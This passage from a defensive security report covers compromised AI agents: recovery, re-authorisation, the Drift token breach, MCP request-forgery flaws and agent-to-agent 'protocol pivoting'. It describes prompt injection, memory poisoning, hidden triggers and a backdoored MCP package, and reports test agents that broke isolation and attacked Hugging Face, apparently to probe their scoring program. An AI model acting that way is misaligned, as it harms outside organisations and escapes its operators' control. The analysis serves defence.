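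Such records would help with the earlier poisoned note, which A sent to C at 10:05, after the attacker took over A at 10:00. C wrote the false account number to the database while working for B, so tracing the write back through delegations leads to B but does not reach A. Starting from A works better, because the investigator can list everything A released after 10:00, find the note, and look for the same hash among the entries in C's memory. This search would miss the note if C had reworded it, because the hash would no longer match.

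Zhou's interaction records would help in that case because they name the recipient as well as the sender. They would show that C received something from A at 10:05, and the investigator could then review what C did afterwards. The records contain only hashes of the messages, so the agents' operators have to keep the messages. If a record is missing, the investigator can't use the records to trace the interactions past that point.

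How far back to search depends on what the earlier checks could detect. If someone replaced A's program, and A passed a fresh measurement of that program at 09:55, the search can start there. After a prompt injection, that check doesn't narrow the search, because A would have passed it whether or not it had already read the hostile text. The search has to go back to when A first read the text, which may be days earlier if the text was in its memory.

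### Rebuilding a peer

Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access, removal from service and repair as responses to a failed attestation. What repair involves depends on how the peer turned:

| Cause | What to rebuild | Keys to replace | What to check before readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The session, with an empty context and without the hostile document | Any that the agent could read | How the agent handles similar documents |
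| Stolen key | Possibly nothing | The stolen key and any derived from it | That every tool refuses the old key |
| Poisoned memory | The memory, from a copy older than the first false entry, or entry by entry | Any that the agent could read | Tasks that used the removed entries |
| Changed tool or model | The approved version | Any that the changed software could use | New measurements, then behaviour |
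| Hidden trigger | The model, using different weights | Any that the agent could use | Behaviour, though tests may miss another trigger |

DynaTrust's replacement agent suits the first and third rows best, because it differs from the original only in its empty memory.

If the operator issues B's new key before rebuilding B, the attacker may get that key too. The safer order is to stop B, block its old keys, save its memory and logs for the investigation, rebuild it, and attest the new copy before releasing any keys to it. Ganesan's rule of releasing keys only to an environment with the expected measurements would enforce that last step in the cloud.

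The expected measurements also need protection. If the attacker altered the master copy the operator uses to rebuild B, and the operator computes the reference value from that copy, the rebuilt B will match that value. The reference value has to come from a version that predates the attack or from a build process the attacker couldn't reach.

### What authority a restored copy may hold

Restoring old software can accidentally restore old permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this for agents that can rewrite, copy and roll back their own software, but its rules apply equally well when an operator does the restoring. Each installed version, called a generation, gets a new number, even if its software is identical to an earlier generation's. A match may justify reusing the code, but the new generation needs its own authorisation.

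Suppose B had permission to spend $100. B had spent $10 when the operator last saved a copy of it and $60 when the operator discovered the compromise. If the system restored the spending record along with the software, the new B could spend another $90, bringing the total to $150. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the $60 remains spent, and the restored copy can inherit at most $40. If the operator starts two copies to catch up on lost work, the two copies have to share that $40.

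A new copy of B stays in quarantine while evidence about it accumulates, and that evidence must come from parties the copy does not control. Three approvals from services with different names are not independent if B's own system controls all three. The system then blocks the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave the compromised B and its replacement working at the same time.

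Revoking a grant also revokes the authority inherited from it. If the operator revokes A's grant and B's authority came from it, B and any copy of B lose that authority, including a copy that was offline at the time. The copy can continue only with a new grant from a source that does not depend on the revoked one. Each generation has one parent in this model, so unlike VERA, it doesn't handle an agent with two delegators.

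Zhu and Wang tested 32 cases in two versions of their system, and all 64 decisions matched the specification. They also simulated crashes at 16 points and applied the rules to two existing self-modifying agents. The prototype does not authenticate callers or check signatures, so these results support the accounting rules but do not show whether an attacker could impersonate an approver.

The rules also apply only to actions that go through a protected tool, and they do not remove false data that the restored B may find in a shared folder.

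## Reports from deployed systems

To rebuild a compromised agent safely, an operator has to find out when it was compromised and which systems still accept its credentials. In a deployed system, people have to work this out afterwards, often from several companies' records, whereas researchers who stage a compromise in an experiment already know both.

### The Drift breach of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records, and some had connected it to their email. A customer approved each connection once, and Drift then presented an OAuth access token with its requests. Salesforce accepted those requests because of an approval the customer might have given long before.

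An attacker stole the tokens and used them to copy data. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the theft for Google and its security firm Mandiant in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft later hired Mandiant to find out how the attacker got in, and SecurityWeek quotes the company's statement on the results. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* explains how the attacker got from Salesloft's code to the tokens.

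| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and explores the Salesloft and Drift systems |
| By 8 August | The attacker has entered Drift's cloud environment, taken customers' tokens and begun using them on Salesforce |
| 9 August | The attacker uses other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
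| 18 August | Last confirmed day of the Salesforce thefts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |
| 7 September | Salesforce and Salesloft are connected again |

The length of the exposure window depends on where the count starts. For Salesforce data, the window was 12 days from the first known misuse to the revocation. Counted from the break-in at GitHub, it was about five months, although the attacker may not have had any customer's token for most of that time. The dates don't include when someone first noticed the thefts, so they don't show how much of the window was detection and how much was response.

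Short-lived access tokens would not have helped much. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker also took refresh tokens, which let their holder get new access tokens without asking the customer again. This is a large-scale case of the automatic-renewal problem described earlier.

The revocation of 20 August left in place the email tokens, which Google had issued and which it revoked about 19 days after their first known use. VERA's tests showed the same failure at organisational boundaries. After revoking the email tokens, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Following that advice meant cutting off some connections that the attacker had never touched, but nobody could yet say which ones.

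A third group of credentials, those contained in the copied records, had no single revocation date. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and the attacker searched the records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate a password that a customer had once pasted into a support request, so each affected company had to search its own records and replace any passwords and keys it found.

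The stolen tokens were genuine, so requests using them would have passed a check of the token alone. The requests looked unusual in other ways. Google's list of warning signs includes the names of the programs that sent them and addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have refused the Tor requests, but it would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's cloud environment, which the attacker had also entered.

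Google counted more than 700 organisations as "potentially impacted" by the breach, and many accounts give that figure as the number it hit. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims could be well above 22, because some companies may not know they were affected or may not disclose it. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had received no notice that the breach affected it, but it investigated and found one exposed email account.

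The reconnection on 7 September is a rare public example of trust restored after a compromise. By then Mandiant's task had grown from finding the cause to verifying that the Drift and Salesloft environments were properly separated. A new token alone would not have provided this outside check of the specific thing that had gone wrong.

The attacker took the tokens and used them directly, without involving the chat agent's language model at any point. The case is therefore good evidence about delegated credentials, but it provides no evidence about whether agents obey a compromised peer.

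### Hostile requests passed to internal tools

In October 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, reported flaws that an attacker could exploit through an agent. The flaws involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to call tools and data sources. An MCP server is the program that receives and carries out these calls. Mohiuddin's reports demonstrate weaknesses and do not describe attacks by criminals.

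Some MCP servers accept a web address from an agent and fetch whatever is there, without checking where the address leads. If the server runs inside a company's network, anyone who can steer the agent can use the server to reach systems that are closed to outsiders. The server treats every request from an approved agent as if someone had vetted it. This inherited trust is no longer justified once the agent reads a document containing hostile instructions.

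*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that fixed the flaw: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin says that findings on five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, are still open.

The evidence is strongest for Google. The CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists Google as the issuer. The flaw has a severity of 8 out of 10. *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a fuller description from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that either an attacker or a malicious prompt could trigger it. For the other four, Stanciuc relies largely on Mohiuddin's account. According to that account, one tool at JPMorgan checked each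 address against an approved list, but a second tool on the same server fetched any address, so an agent refused by the first could have used the second.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. Five repairs are consistent with that prediction. But Mohiuddin was looking for this mistake, and the number of servers examined without finding it matters as much as the number that had it. JPMorgan's component also began as a copy of an Amazon project, but it did not inherit the flaw from that project, which never fetched an address supplied by the caller.

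#### From a careless server to an obedient peer

*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"), a Russian news article, makes the larger claim that one agent can hand hostile text to the next as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts another agent in the same system, though it might have refused an outsider. Unlike Stanciuc's list of affected organisations, the article's list includes the security firm Rapid7, whose flaw had a severity of only 2.7, and leaves out Tangerang.

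Mohiuddin calls the pattern protocol pivoting and described it in June in a draft filed under the name Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. It has four steps:

1. Hostile text reaches an agent that uses MCP.
2. The agent calls an internal tool as the text directs.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
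4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The five repairs concern step 2, where a server acts on an unchecked request. Only step 3 would show inherited trust between agents. The draft reports no test of that step and calls movement across protocols an area for further analysis. Its detection tool had run only on test programs built to contain the flaws.

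In the Russian article, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that all this is a form of prompt injection. He is plainly right about the first step. The third step adds something only if the second agent would have refused the same text from a stranger, and neither the laboratory experiments nor Mohiuddin's reports establish whether it would have.

The dispute makes little practical difference to a server's owner, because Google's repair adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses that apply whether the calling agent is honest, injected or acting for an injected peer. The repair also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects a moment later. The draft therefore requires servers to check the address at the time of connection.

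### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI described the events in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month.

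METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them, or roughly 58%, joined the attack.

These figures show that agents can influence one another on a large scale without any connection their operator knows about. They are weaker evidence about inherited trust. An agent that joined after reading a message may have relied on the sender, perhaps because earlier messages had been useful. But it may instead have judged that the plan would help with its own test, or come up with the same plan independently. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the test's scoring program worked. Every agent in the test had a reason to want to understand this, no matter who suggested the attack.

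Settling the question would take a comparison with similar agents that did not read the board, and the share that joined doesn't provide one.

The incident also doesn't fit the usual sequence, in which a trusted peer is later compromised. No orchestrator had vouched for the other agents on the board, and no outside attacker took one over. The assumption that the agents were isolated is the clearer example of an old decision left in place. It remained in place for at least nine days, from the start of the attack until OpenAI traced the attack.

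VERA would have had no delegation to cut here, so an operator in this position has to close the channel or stop the agents.

### What MCP and A2A leave to the deployer

MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol agents use to exchange tasks, cover only part of what revalidation needs. MCP's maintainers released a large revision on 28 July 2026.

| Need | What the protocols provide | What the deployer has to add |
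| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer identity | Authorisation through OAuth in MCP; published agent descriptions in A2A | A check that the description is genuine and that the token's holder is still intact |
| Renewed authorisation | MCP requests that do not depend on a stored session | A decision at each call about whether this request is still acceptable |
| Cancellation | A way to ask for it in A2A, with no guarantee of success | A block at the tool, so that work already under way cannot take effect |

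Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new MCP specification moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to individual servers and their developers. Meiri, a researcher at Akamai, a security company that sells protection for such systems, reaches the same conclusion. Both writers interpret the design and do not measure what developers have done with it. The main software kits supported the new version from the first day, so developers already have to decide how to handle this enforcement.

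In a June draft, Syed says that MCP has no binding security requirements, but the draft predates the MCP revision, which Kale describes as using OAuth-based authorisation. Drift's stolen tokens passed this kind of check.

The revision also makes the core of MCP stateless, so a server need not store information about a caller between requests. This could help with revalidation, since the server has no earlier login to rely on. A flaw in the MCP server of Grafana, a company that makes monitoring software, shows the danger of relying on sessions. SC Media reports that the server checked whether a session identifier had the right format but did not check for a valid credential, so a caller could invent an identifier and use the tools without logging in. Removing sessions prevents this mistake, but a developer can still forget to check the token sent with each request.

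Meiri notes that the new version also adds background tasks. Such a task can continue long after the request that started it, so the deployer has to check permission again while it runs. The deployer also can't assume that a confirmed cancellation has stopped the task, as Khan's tests of other software showed.

Tools can also change after an operator approves them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that some agents are set to fetch the latest version of an MCP server every time they load, so they run whatever the publisher releases next. CloudSEK, a security company, describes the postmark-mcp package, which contained a backdoor in September 2025, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use. Pinning the approved version would prevent silent changes, but it would also delay security fixes until someone approves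 them.

Neither protocol yet gives an outsider good evidence of what an agent did. A post by the Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes an operator's own logs from evidence that a sceptical auditor, or another organisation's agent, could check without trusting the operator, and it treats the latter as unfinished work. Signed records of outputs, like those Liu and Yu propose, are one candidate. Until such evidence is in common use, a company that learns a partner has been compromised has to ask the partner what the partner's agent sent.

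### Guidance for agents that cross organisations

The framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026 with funding from the Australian government's industry department, is the fullest official guidance on agents that work across organisations. It recommends authorisation at every privileged step, so that an agent's place in the system is not enough to get a request approved.

How much checking each request achieves depends on what the check examines. At Salesforce, checking Drift's token on every query would have approved every query the attacker made. A check that also considered the sender's address or the amount of data requested might have refused some of them. For a peer that has read hostile text, it would help to check where the instruction came from, but that information isn't usually available to a tool.

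Reid and colleagues divide deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent and can shut any of them down. In the next, which they call federated, several organisations follow agreed rules, and each can act only on its own part. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation can apply fewer controls by itself in each successive case.

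Because of this division, no single party could have ended the whole exposure in the Drift breach. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel one set of tokens, Google could cancel another, and only the customers could replace the passwords in their own records. Such organisations would need to agree in advance who notifies whom and how fast. Control was also divided in the Hugging Face incident, where the victim could disclose the attack but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

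By its own account, the framework selects risks and controls based on current evidence instead of listing them all, and it makes no policy recommendations. It describes what an organisation could do but doesn't show how many organisations do it.

A draft by Syed gives more detailed instructions to people who run MCP servers. It tells them to treat everything an agent sends as untrusted, to use controls outside the server program to limit its network access, and to keep logs that show who made each call. The network limits are especially useful against a compromised peer because they still work if the server's own checks fail. The draft is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed standard, although it uses the same "MUST" and "SHOULD" as one. It expires on 3 December 2026.

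After the Drift breach, Google advised customers to review every integration connected to Drift, replace its credentials, search their own data for exposed secrets and limit how long a session can last. Much of this means listing inherited trust after the breach. A company that already had such a list could have started revoking access on the first day.

### Surveys and the missing denominator

Security companies have tried to measure how common the weaknesses are. Their figures are large, and they also sell products that address the problem.

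Help Net Security summarises a study by one such company, Noma Security, of hundreds of popular MCP servers and of skills (sets of written instructions that an agent loads). The study found that a typical large company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. The most common risk was the ability to change data. An attacker could misuse that ability, but many of these tools are there to change data. Agent C's write access to the supplier database would count as such a risk even if every check around it worked.

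CloudSEK cites a search by another firm, Knostic, that found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who asked. If those were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of the exposed servers did the same. The result applies only to servers that a public search can find, not to those inside company networks. Showing a list of tools is also less serious than letting a stranger use them.

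CloudSEK cites another scan, by BlueRock Security, that covered more than 7,000 servers and classed 36.7% as vulnerable to the kind of flaw Mohiuddin reported. This somewhat supports the view that the mistake is common, but it doesn't show how many of those servers anyone uses, how many sit next to valuable systems, or how often an attacker has steered an agent into one.

There is less evidence of actual attempts. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* acknowledges that the best-known cases of injected agents are research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study of a large archive of public web pages, which found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That rise is hard to interpret without the starting number, and malicious text on a web page does harm only if an agent reads and follows it.

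Case reports have a different bias, because they mostly cover compromises that lasted long enough or did enough damage to be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trusted peers are compromised in a year. In 90 cases, a token expires within the hour and the attacker gives up. In the other 10, the attacker keeps access for more than a week. If half of the long cases and one in a hundred of the short ones become public, about six reports will appear, and five of them will describe a long exposure. A reader would conclude that most compromises last more than a week, when only a tenth do.

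Reports can also undercount misuse. A peer that quietly alters a few payments may never appear in one, and Elastic discovered its exposed email account only because it checked without being told to. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to pick connections between agents at random, including ones nobody suspects, and check each for misuse. The companies that run the agents have the necessary logs but little reason to publish what they find.
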